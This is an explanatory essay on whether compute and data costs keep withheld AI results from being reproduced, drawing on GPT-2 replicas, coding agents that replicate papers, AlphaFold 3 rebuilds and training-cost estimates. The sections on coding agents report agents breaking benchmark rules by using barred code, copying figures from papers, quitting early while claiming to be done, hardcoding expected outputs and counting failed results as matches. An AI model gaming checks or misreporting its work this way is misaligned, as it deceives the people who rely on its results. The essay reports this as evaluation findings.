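# Training compute and curated data as barriers to reproducing AI research

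## Withheld AI results and what others need to reproduce them

AI researchers have a strong tradition of publishing their methods, and many also post their code and data. But a developer that fears misuse of a result may withhold part of it, whether the idea, the code, the data or the finished model. It may also publish late, or only to a few people. Withholding works as long as outsiders cannot easily produce the same thing. In 2019, people publicly disputed how easily outsiders could reproduce the language model GPT-2.

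The research lab OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. The lab worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. So it published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the 1.5 billion numbers produced by training.

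*The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) reports that some researchers supported OpenAI's decision to withhold the model and welcomed the conversation, while many prominent ones attacked it. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a way to create hype. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the work. It expected withholding the model only to limit how many organisations might do so at first and to give the field more time for discussion.

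OpenAI then released the model in stages: 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that each stage let OpenAI study the risks of a smaller model before it decided about a larger one.

### Two student replicas

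In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that the project took about 200 hours and that he spent €600–800 of his own money building the dataset and testing the code. A Google programme for researchers lent him the chips for the heavy computing free of charge. He said he would release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

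Within a week Leahy had changed his mind. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes how this happened. A call with OpenAI staff taught Leahy more about possible misuse but left him inclined to release. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does theoretical work on how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he worried about the precedent. He argued that researchers needed a habit of caution in place before anyone built something dangerous, and that Leahy could become famous as the person who broke it. Leahy agreed at once. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* he argued that the field should respect people who delay a release over safety concerns, even when the concerns prove wrong.

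Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was weaker than he had thought, so he was giving up less by withholding it. His *Addendum*, published the same day, compares the two models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). On three standard tests, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and Leahy's copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. He still thought someone could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model, which gave him one practical reason to withhold it besides the symbolic one.

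The next replica, OpenGPT-2, worked. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, posted the 1.5-billion-parameter model and its weights on 22 August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its own model of that size. Shevlane found that OpenGPT-2's reported scores were generally slightly worse than those of the full GPT-2 but better than those of the 774-million-parameter version.

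Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019) argued in *OpenGPT-2* for releasing their replication of GPT-2. They wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, but two students with no experience in language modelling had replicated many of its results, and plenty of others could do the same. They also argued that releasing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best available means of detecting machine-written text. Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported that it knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size model. Gokaslan and Cohen also told WIRED that, based on OpenAI's own evidence, their model would not be much more dangerous than the versions already public.

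They estimated the cloud price of training OpenGPT-2 once at about $50,000. That is close to the roughly $43,000 that Wikipedia's article on *GPT-2* gives for OpenAI's own run, based on an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole Brown project used about $500,000 of free Google computing, because the students trained ten models with different settings, the first of which turned out best. He regarded most of that computing as wasted and thought a frugal person willing to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000.

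OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release. One of Shevlane's interviewees at the lab admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

### What a trained model is, and what it takes to make one again

A language model consists of a fairly short program that specifies a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, computers run the program on a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. They repeat this across the whole dataset. Training compute is the number of arithmetic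 operations all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The result is a file containing the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines training as the process of producing them.

An outsider without the file of trained model weights must produce a new one, which requires the idea, the code, the data, the compute and some practical skill.

OpenAI had published the idea behind GPT-2, explaining in the paper that the model was a direct scale-up of the lab's earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

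Most of the code was also available. Leahy told Shevlane that the code OpenAI released with the small model was "basically 80% of what you need"; he had to write the parts that read the data and run the training. Gokaslan and Cohen started from the training code that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had published for Grover, a similar model, and reused most of Grover's settings. Writing new code from a published description, without using the original code, is called reimplementation.

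Recreating the data took more guesswork. OpenAI had explained that it collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma" points, a sign that other users found the link worthwhile, but it gave few details of how it cleaned the text. The Brown students took links from an existing archive of Reddit posts and extracted the text of the pages. They kept only English, removed near-duplicates and very short documents, and left out Wikipedia because several standard tests draw on it. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's. They published the result as OpenWebText, so later teams could skip this work. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that OpenWebText became the most downloaded of roughly 20,000 datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads in one month.

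Leahy considered compute the main bottleneck. His first chips lacked the memory for a model of this size, and he had basically given up. Then Google's staff, who had asked him for feedback on the hardware, offered him a far larger cluster. He valued the computing he used at around $43,000. According to Gokaslan, Google was generous because it wanted published examples of large models running on its own chips, which competed with NVIDIA's.

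Practical skill is harder to price, but Leahy's replica shows how lacking it can hurt a replication. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and matched his code to the paper as closely as he could. The paper left out some of the training settings, so he guessed them. He also used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, because the usual one would not fit in his chips' memory. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important optimisation settings.

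Replication, unlike reimplementation, means obtaining the same result again, which takes code, data and a completed training run. Leahy reimplemented GPT-2 but did not replicate it, while Gokaslan and Cohen came close to doing so.

Anyone who downloads a model's released weights has the result of the training run and can run the model with a short, widely available program. To use it, they don't need the training code, the dataset, the training compute or the skill required to train a model successfully.

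Publishing code alone helps others much less. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of models trained on satellite imagery and similar data, found that 39% of papers release no weights. About half of those, 19% of the whole sample, offer a public code repository, so anyone who wants to use one of these models has to try to retrain it. Weights can also leak before their owner intends to release them. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company offered it through a hosted service in 2022. A developer generally cannot reverse a release of weights, even if it discovers the risks afterwards.

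### The argument from compute and data

To reproduce a withheld AI result, an outsider needs code, compute, data and skill. The case of GPT-2 suggests a general argument about which of these requirements prevent others from reproducing a result. The argument assumes that the idea is already known, and it counts skill along with code.

1. Code is cheap to rewrite. Given a published description and today's open software and AI coding agents, an outsider can produce a working version without the authors' own code.
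2. Open code does not make training compute cheap. Anyone may copy the program for nothing, but whoever runs the training must still find the chips and the electricity.
3. Open code does not make datasets cheap either. Someone still has to collect and filter the training data, and in some cases label or write it.
4. Withholding therefore protects a result in proportion to what its compute and its data cost.
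5. Restraint therefore belongs with expensive results.

Premises 1 to 3 are about prices. Premise 4 connects prices to safety through what can be called protective value, which is the harm that withholding prevents, both by delaying people and by excluding those who cannot pay at all. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a reason for this connection. In its framework, whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing independently. According to Premise 4, compute and data largely determine how many people could. OpenGPT-2 is an example of a barrier that was too low. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, likewise describes how a bad actor with enough skill and compute could have done what the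 students did.

The fifth premise is that caution should go where withholding results is effective. On this view, keeping a finding secret when it takes an afternoon to repeat makes the field somewhat less open and adds almost no safety. Frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, are far harder to reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing state-of-the-art general-purpose models at hundreds of millions of dollars for data, compute and talent, and concludes that independent researchers cannot afford to replicate them. The premise does not imply that expensive results are always the most dangerous.

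If the protection gained by withholding a model is proportional to the cost of training it, that protection shrinks as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20, though only for the smallest of the four sizes. A lab that withholds a model therefore delays replication without knowing for how long. For GPT-2, the delay was a little over six months, and its replicators did not have to wait for prices to fall.

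## How cheap it has become to rewrite unpublished code

The students who copied GPT-2 in 2019 could start from published code. Under Premise 1, even an outsider who has only a published description can write a working program from it with little effort. For many papers, free software had made this possible well before AI coding agents could help.

### What a deep learning framework does

Researchers build nearly all neural networks with a deep learning framework, a free software library such as PyTorch or Google's JAX. The framework's most important function is to calculate, for every weight in the model, the derivative of the error, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Training requires these derivatives. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $wx$ for an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. The squared error is $(wx - y)^2$, and its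 derivative with respect to $w$ is $2x(wx - y)$. If that number is positive, lowering $w$ slightly reduces the error.

A real model has millions or billions of weights and a long chain of operations between the input and the error. Programmers once derived the formulas for the derivatives by hand and redid them whenever they changed the design. A framework instead uses automatic differentiation. It records the operations, each of which has a known derivative, and works backwards from the error, combining the derivatives by the chain rule. The programmer writes only the calculation from the input to the prediction.

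Frameworks also come with ready-made parts. If a paper describes a model with twelve transformer layers and twelve attention heads, trained with the Adam optimiser, PyTorch already has a function for each, so a sentence of the paper takes a line or two of code to implement. Running the same program on eight chips instead of one can take only a few extra lines. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the weights and works on a different share of the data, and the framework averages the derivatives at each step so that the copies stay identical.

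So a paper's method section is often enough to rewrite the code. It gives the layers, their sizes, the error to minimise and the optimiser, and the framework supplies the rest. The difficulty is what the paper omits, such as how the researchers cleaned the data or which settings they tried and dropped. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) compares a paper to a lossy compression of the research behind it. Such gaps probably weakened Leahy's copy of GPT-2.

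### Coding agents that work from the paper alone

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and react to the results without a person directing each step. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents could replicate AI research from a paper. It used 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for special presentation. For each one, an agent received the paper and clarifications from its authors, and had to write all the code and run the experiments.

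The agents could search the web, but the rules barred them from the authors' code and from anyone else's replication. The researchers caught 10 violations in 646 runs and scored the offending runs zero. Each agent had one A10, a modest data-centre chip, for at most 12 hours, plus $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's paid services. Afterwards, the researchers ran the agent's code from scratch on a fresh machine, which made it harder for an agent to pass by copying numbers from the paper.

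To grade the attempts, the researchers worked with an author of each paper to break the replications into 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total, weighted by importance. About 3,700 items test whether the code implements something correctly, about 4,100 whether a particular step ran, and only 566 whether a result matches the paper. Grading a single attempt took human experts tens of hours, so a language model graded them instead, for about $66 per attempt.

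In April 2025 the best agent in the main test, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored under 10%. Scores were low partly because all the models except Claude often ended their runs early, with a message that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and prompted the models to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%.

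Eight machine learning PhD students and graduates attempted four of the papers under similar conditions, with AI assistants allowed. On three of those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. A 12-hour attempt by o1 cost around $400 in model fees, far less than two days of an expert's time, so even in early 2025 an agent was a cheap way to get a partial draft.

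Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version of the test, in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. o1 scored 43.4% on this version. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published scores on it for its new model, Qwen3.8-Max, and several competitors.

| Model | Scores published | What the judge graded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | Code, execution and results | 21.0% |
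| o1, unable to stop early | April 2025 | Code, execution and results | 24.4% |
| o1, unable to stop early | April 2025 | Code only | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | August 2026 | Code only | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | Code only | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | Code only | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Code only | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Code only | 93.0% |

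The fair comparison for 93.0% is therefore 43.4%, not 21.0%. It is still a rough comparison, because Qwen used a different judge and let the models stop when they chose. A high code score also doesn't guarantee the published result. Across o1's attempts, the code-only and full scores had a correlation of just 0.48. Most of the papers' original code is also online, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might learn it in training. Even allowing for these problems, agents got much better at writing research code in sixteen months.

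Qwen also released the weights of the model on which Qwen3.8-Max is based, so outsiders can run that model on their own or rented machines. A developer that withholds its code therefore can't count on AI companies to make their models refuse to rewrite it.

### Running the code and checking the numbers

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, did run the rewritten code. They gave OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.4, four papers on using machine learning to solve or discover the equations of physical systems, and did not let it use the authors' code. The agent replicated each paper three times, each time from scratch. It worked on a laptop and could send heavier jobs to a university cluster. Each run took between 1.2 and 13.0 hours.

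Hans and Bilionis noticed that agents often stop halfway, or count a figure copied from the paper as a result. So they made the agent list every claim it had to reproduce and record which run produced each piece of evidence. Separate checks rejected any claim without such a record, and if the agent stopped too soon, it received a prepared message to continue. Across the twelve runs, the agent listed 158 targets and matched all of them.

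That result is weaker than it sounds, because the agent wrote both the list of targets and the rule for accepting each match. For one paper, it listed 8 targets in two of the runs and 25 in the third. Hans and Bilionis therefore did a second check with fixed thresholds, based mostly on the accuracy reported in the original papers. Of 39 numerical results, 37 fell within the thresholds. The agent had counted the other two as matches, although one had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and the other had an error of 16.4% against a threshold of 10%.

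Repeated runs also differed widely in precision. The error in one coefficient was 7.3% in the first run, 0.14% in the second and 0.014% in the third. The papers often leave out the random seeds and sampled training data that determine the exact outcome, so an exact repeat was never possible, and some of the agent's results were more accurate than the originals. Three of the four papers date from 2016 and 2017 and describe well-known methods, so GPT-5.4's training data probably included other people's code for them. It would not include such code for a newly withheld result. Still, getting 37 of 39 results in an afternoon or a night is close enough for someone who wants a working method.

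Falck and colleagues set tighter limits, giving their agents 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200 chip to recreate a single figure from a paper. If the full experiment would not fit within those limits, the agents were to run the most faithful smaller version. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct GPT-5.5 as its programmer, and their automated judge preferred its work to that of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 alone on most tasks. They report that Faraday was less prone than those models to write the expected output straight into the code or take shortcuts that flattered its result, which suggests that further training can reduce carelessness about science in agents that already write excellent code.

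### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is much harder to rewrite than the fairly compact experiments described in the papers in these tests. Google DeepMind's model predicts the three-dimensional shapes that proteins form with each other and with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It combines several unusual components with a long pipeline for preparing biological data. DeepMind published it in *Nature* in May 2024 without code, but with a detailed supplement on the method.

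Chai Discovery had a counterpart to AlphaFold 3, called Chai-1, by October 2024. The company reports a 77% success rate for Chai-1 on PoseBusters, a test of how well a model places small molecules in proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.

Boltz-1 followed in November, six months after the *Nature* paper. Ouyang reports in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that a team of doctoral students at MIT built it in four months. DeepMind had just released the code for running AlphaFold 3 but not for training it, and the students had asked for the weights but not yet received them. They worked from the supplement, which may have contained errors. One formula for weighting the training error added two quantities that earlier work on the same technique had multiplied. The students also found that a different order of operations worked better in two parts of the model. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues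 write in *Boltz-1*, the first version of their paper, that some of these differences might be reporting mistakes in the AlphaFold 3 manuscript. Ligo Biosciences, which was also rebuilding the model, had independently noticed one of the ordering problems.

Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, describe training their model on public data. They used structures from the Protein Data Bank, the worldwide archive of experimentally determined molecular structures, with the same cut-off date as AlphaFold 3. They added about 270,000 structures from OpenFold, an open project that had already retrained AlphaFold 2. They relied on the US Department of Energy and the company Genesis Therapeutics for chips. They trained for 68,000 steps on 128 examples at a time, whereas DeepMind had used nearly 150,000 steps on 256 for AlphaFold 3, so Boltz-1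 took roughly a quarter of the computing time.

In the team's own comparison, AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, probably because DeepMind had extra training data for DNA and RNA. For proteins binding to each other or to small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error. Both models often produced physically impossible structures, for example with atoms too close together, and only about 58% of AlphaFold 3's predictions for small molecules passed a set of physical checks. The students' modified version of their model, Boltz-1x, passed 97% of the time.

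ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a third reimplementation, Protenix, in January 2025. Anyone can install it from PyPI, whose *Protenix* page describes it as a PyTorch reproduction that users can train themselves. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance released Protenix-v1 in February 2026 and reported that it was the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests while matching its data cut-off, model size and computing budget per prediction.

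Developers tend to choose tests that suit their models, so outside comparisons are more reliable. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and the earlier version of Protenix on 2,600 protein–molecule structures published after the models' training data ended. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than the others, and all four models got the shape of the binding site right in 90% to 92% of cases. All four did much worse on molecules bound in ways unlike those in their training data, so the three reproductions share AlphaFold 3's main weakness. Škrinjar and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3's lead may come from longer training or different choices in sampling the data, details that rewriting the code does not determine.

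The gap is clearer on some specialised tasks. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* reports that AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and T-cell receptors attach to their targets. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* reports that Boltz-2 improves on its predecessor, Boltz-1, but is still slightly behind AlphaFold 3.

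Leaving the code unpublished gave DeepMind about five months before the first close competitor appeared, and less than two years before an open model reported better results. The teams did the early work in 2024, when coding agents were far weaker than those in Qwen's table. The code also needs to be rewritten only once. The MIT team published its training code, data and weights under a licence that allows any use, so later teams didn't have to repeat the four months of work.

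### Where the evidence for cheap code runs out

AlphaFold 3 supports premise 1 under favourable conditions: a long and mostly accurate description, public data and donated chips. The agents had favourable conditions too. Starace and colleagues excluded papers from PaperBench if the experiments needed several machines working together or the authors had collected new data from people. They also required enough detail for a reader to replicate the work, and then added the authors' clarifications. These choices were sensible for a test of coding and experimental skill, but they removed the expensive computing and data that premises 2 and 3 concern. A developer that wants to stop replication will not answer questions about its method, and it can publish a much thinner description or none.

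A model too large for one chip also has to be split across several, by layer or within layers, and engineers must schedule the data transfers between them so that expensive chips don't sit idle. When thousands of chips run for weeks, some will break, so the software must save its progress, detect the fault and resume. Training can become unstable at a size where nobody has tried the settings before, and each attempted fix uses more chip time. Frameworks provide tools for splitting models and saving progress, but engineers still have to decide how to split the model and work out why a run is failing. They learn much of this by working on large runs, which few organisations can afford.

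The Boltz-1 team had a mild version of this problem. "The biggest challenge was the scale," Corso told Ouyang; the project used more data, training and compute than anything the laboratory had done. Most academic groups in the field use only a handful of chips at once. Because full-size training was expensive, the students tested their design changes on smaller models and could not confirm each one at full size. They also trained on smaller sections of each molecular structure than they would have liked, and suspected this was one reason the first version sometimes placed whole protein chains on top of each other.

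This was a small project by the standards of language models. Protenix-v1, which follows the same general design, has 368 million parameters, about a quarter as many as GPT-2. If a model of roughly that size was hard for a strong university group to reproduce, a frontier language model would require far more engineering experience, even without counting the cost of the training run.

Preparing the data also took skill. Wohlwend told Ouyang that the Protein Data Bank was built for biologists and contains many odd cases that a team discovers only by trial and error. He described long nights with the data to MIT News and said there are "no shortcuts" to the knowledge it required.

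The original argument counts skill along with code, and this is the weakest part of premise 1. Boltz-1 and Leahy's GPT-2 are only two cases, but in both the team had a published method and borrowed chips and still struggled to train a good model. Agents may also reduce the need for this skill. In the runs by Hans and Bilionis, the agent decided when to use the cluster and replaced 25 of its runs after failures or mistakes. But those were short jobs on machines with eight chips each, where a failed attempt used little compute. On a cluster of thousands of chips, an agent or an engineer gets far fewer chances to learn from a mistake.

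## What training compute costs and why open code does not remove the cost

Premise 2, that free code does not make training compute cheap, is hard to dispute. The open questions are how much the compute costs and whether that cost prevents anyone from reproducing the research.

### Counting the operations

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for the operations that training takes:

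$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or $2N$ per token. Computing the derivatives backwards from the error takes about twice as many, another $4N$.

GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 successor to GPT-2, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives $6 \times 175 \times 10^9 \times 300 \times 10^9$, or $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, almost exactly the commonly cited $3.14 \times 10^{23}$.

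The rule is less exact for some models. It omits the compute that grows with the length of text a model considers at once, because this was small in the models Kaplan and colleagues studied. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, $N$ should count only the weights in use. Reinforcement learning also adds compute, because the model has to generate many attempts at a task to learn from them.

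An outsider can't save much by training for less time. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the training compute, when the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data well. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The trend must eventually flatten, but it held across many orders of magnitude, and it applies to anyone who runs the same program.

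### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, use this formula to turn FLOP into money:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Most developers train on chips called GPUs. A GPU's peak speed is the number of operations it could do each second if it never had to wait. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and utilisation is the fraction of peak speed they achieve. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the useful work one chip does in an hour.

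NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation it does about $1.25 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP an hour. An index of completed rentals put the price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table applies these numbers to GPT-3 and to a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, a round figure for a large frontier model.

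| | GPT-3 | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPU-hours at 35% utilisation | 252,000 | 80 million |
| Cost at 35% utilisation | $0.7 million | $220 million |
| Cost at 15% utilisation | $1.6 million | $510 million |
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days, at 35% | about 120 | about 37,000 |
| Time on one server with eight H100s, at 35% | 3.6 years | over 1,100 years |

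A start-up or a well-funded university group could pay for the GPT-3 run today, but hardly any of them could afford the larger run, even though the code might be nearly the same.

The cost of training depends heavily on utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends most of its time generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently. At 10% utilisation, $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $770 million.

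Open code does save money, because it includes years of engineers' work on keeping chips busy. A team that raises its utilisation from 15% to 35% cuts its bill by more than half. But even at 100% utilisation, which nobody achieves on a large run, the $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $77 million. Lower-precision arithmetic reduces this minimum somewhat. For a model trained with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 1.5 times as high. Better software can make a run several times cheaper, but a frontier run would still cost tens of millions of dollars.

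### Renting a cluster and owning one

The hourly price applies to an outsider who wants to train a single model and then return the chips. A company that owns its chips calculates the cost differently. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but that the final training run cost about $40 million, including electricity.

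The difference arises because the chips are still useful after the run. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones appear, and they count only the value lost during the run as part of its cost. When they priced the same kinds of runs at cloud rental rates, the costs were about twice as high on average. So a lab that can keep its chips busy with other work trains more cheaply than an occasional renter. Someone who can't rent, perhaps because no provider will accept them as a customer, has to pay the full purchase price up front and hope to recover some of it by selling the chips later.

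Renting also requires a provider with enough free chips in one place, and 37,000 connected H100s for three months is an unusual order. A renter who collects spare chips from many providers lacks the network between servers, which Cottier and colleagues estimate at roughly a fifth of a cluster's cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight supply and a rise of about 30% in GPU-hour prices during the first months of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the increase for H100s at 40% and describes a rush to rent cloud providers' chips. The median advertised price in October was $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes. At that price the larger run would cost about $280 million, though big customers usually negotiate a lower one.

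The leading labs can easily afford such a run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented. If OpenAI could use all of it for one job at 35% utilisation, it would finish $10^{26}$ FLOP in two days. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $220 million run would be about 2% of that. The price of a final training run therefore keeps out universities, small companies and most criminals, but not the lab's main competitors.

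### What a lab spends before the final run

The cost formula estimates the cost of a training run with known settings, but a lab first has to find those settings. It trains small models to compare ideas, generates synthetic data, repeats promising experiments at larger sizes and trains some models it never releases. The lab's R&D compute is the total used for this work and the final training run.

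Companies rarely disclose how they divide their R&D compute spending. But two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to report their total R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those totals with the estimated cost of training each company's released models. They shifted the release dates by one quarter because a company pays for the work months before a model comes out. They also compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

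| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's final runs cost about $0.5 billion of its $5 billion. The percentages are rough, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not also remove the cost of the research behind those models from the total. The percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of computing operations is probably larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix failed jobs or decide what to try next.

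An older estimate by Cottier and colleagues is much lower. They judged that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this on GPT-3, two open models of similar size and Meta's general use of its chips. For GPT-4, they put the hardware cost of the whole development at about $90 million. Part of the gap may reflect a change in how labs work, but the estimates also measure different things. Cottier and colleagues tried to count the compute used for one model, whereas OpenAI's $5 billion covers everything its researchers did that year, including basic research that may only help later models. Ten times the price of the final run is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical cost for one model.

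Even so, the exploration changes what withholding can achieve. Suppose that a lab keeps its weights secret but publishes exactly how it trained them. An outsider then has to pay only for the final run. If the lab keeps the recipe secret too, meaning the design, the settings and the mixture of data, the outsider must also pay for whatever exploration they cannot avoid. Write $F$ for the price of the final run, $E$ for the lab's other R&D compute and $s$ for the share of the exploration that an outsider can skip. The outsider's compute bill is then

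$$F + (1 - s)E$$

With OpenAI's figures for 2024, the final run ($F$) costs $0.5 billion and exploration ($E$) costs $4.5 billion. An outsider who needs no exploration pays $0.5 billion, and one who has to repeat all of it pays $5 billion. One who can skip 90% of it pays $0.95 billion, so the remaining 10% nearly doubles the cost. In the original argument, the idea was already known. Where it isn't, keeping the recipe secret can protect a model better than the price of the final run suggests.

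How well it works depends on $s$. Denain and Wu say rivals can raise $s$ through publications, rumours, training on a leading model's outputs and studying its behaviour for signs of how it was built. Knowing that something is possible also helps a competitor decide where to look. If followers skip a lot of exploration this way, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

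### How much compute it takes to find a better method

An outsider who can't learn the recipe might rediscover it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute such discoveries have taken. Barnett listed 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each improvement, he added up the FLOP for every model trained in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

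Many of the compute figures are small. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly every language model since, took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. At the utilisation and price in the worked examples, the same computation would take 32 hours on one H100 and cost less than $100. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations, took $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or about $1,400. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

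Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the improvements with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half using only eight H100s. This is evidence against the idea that exploration is a strong barrier, since a small group can afford eight chips.

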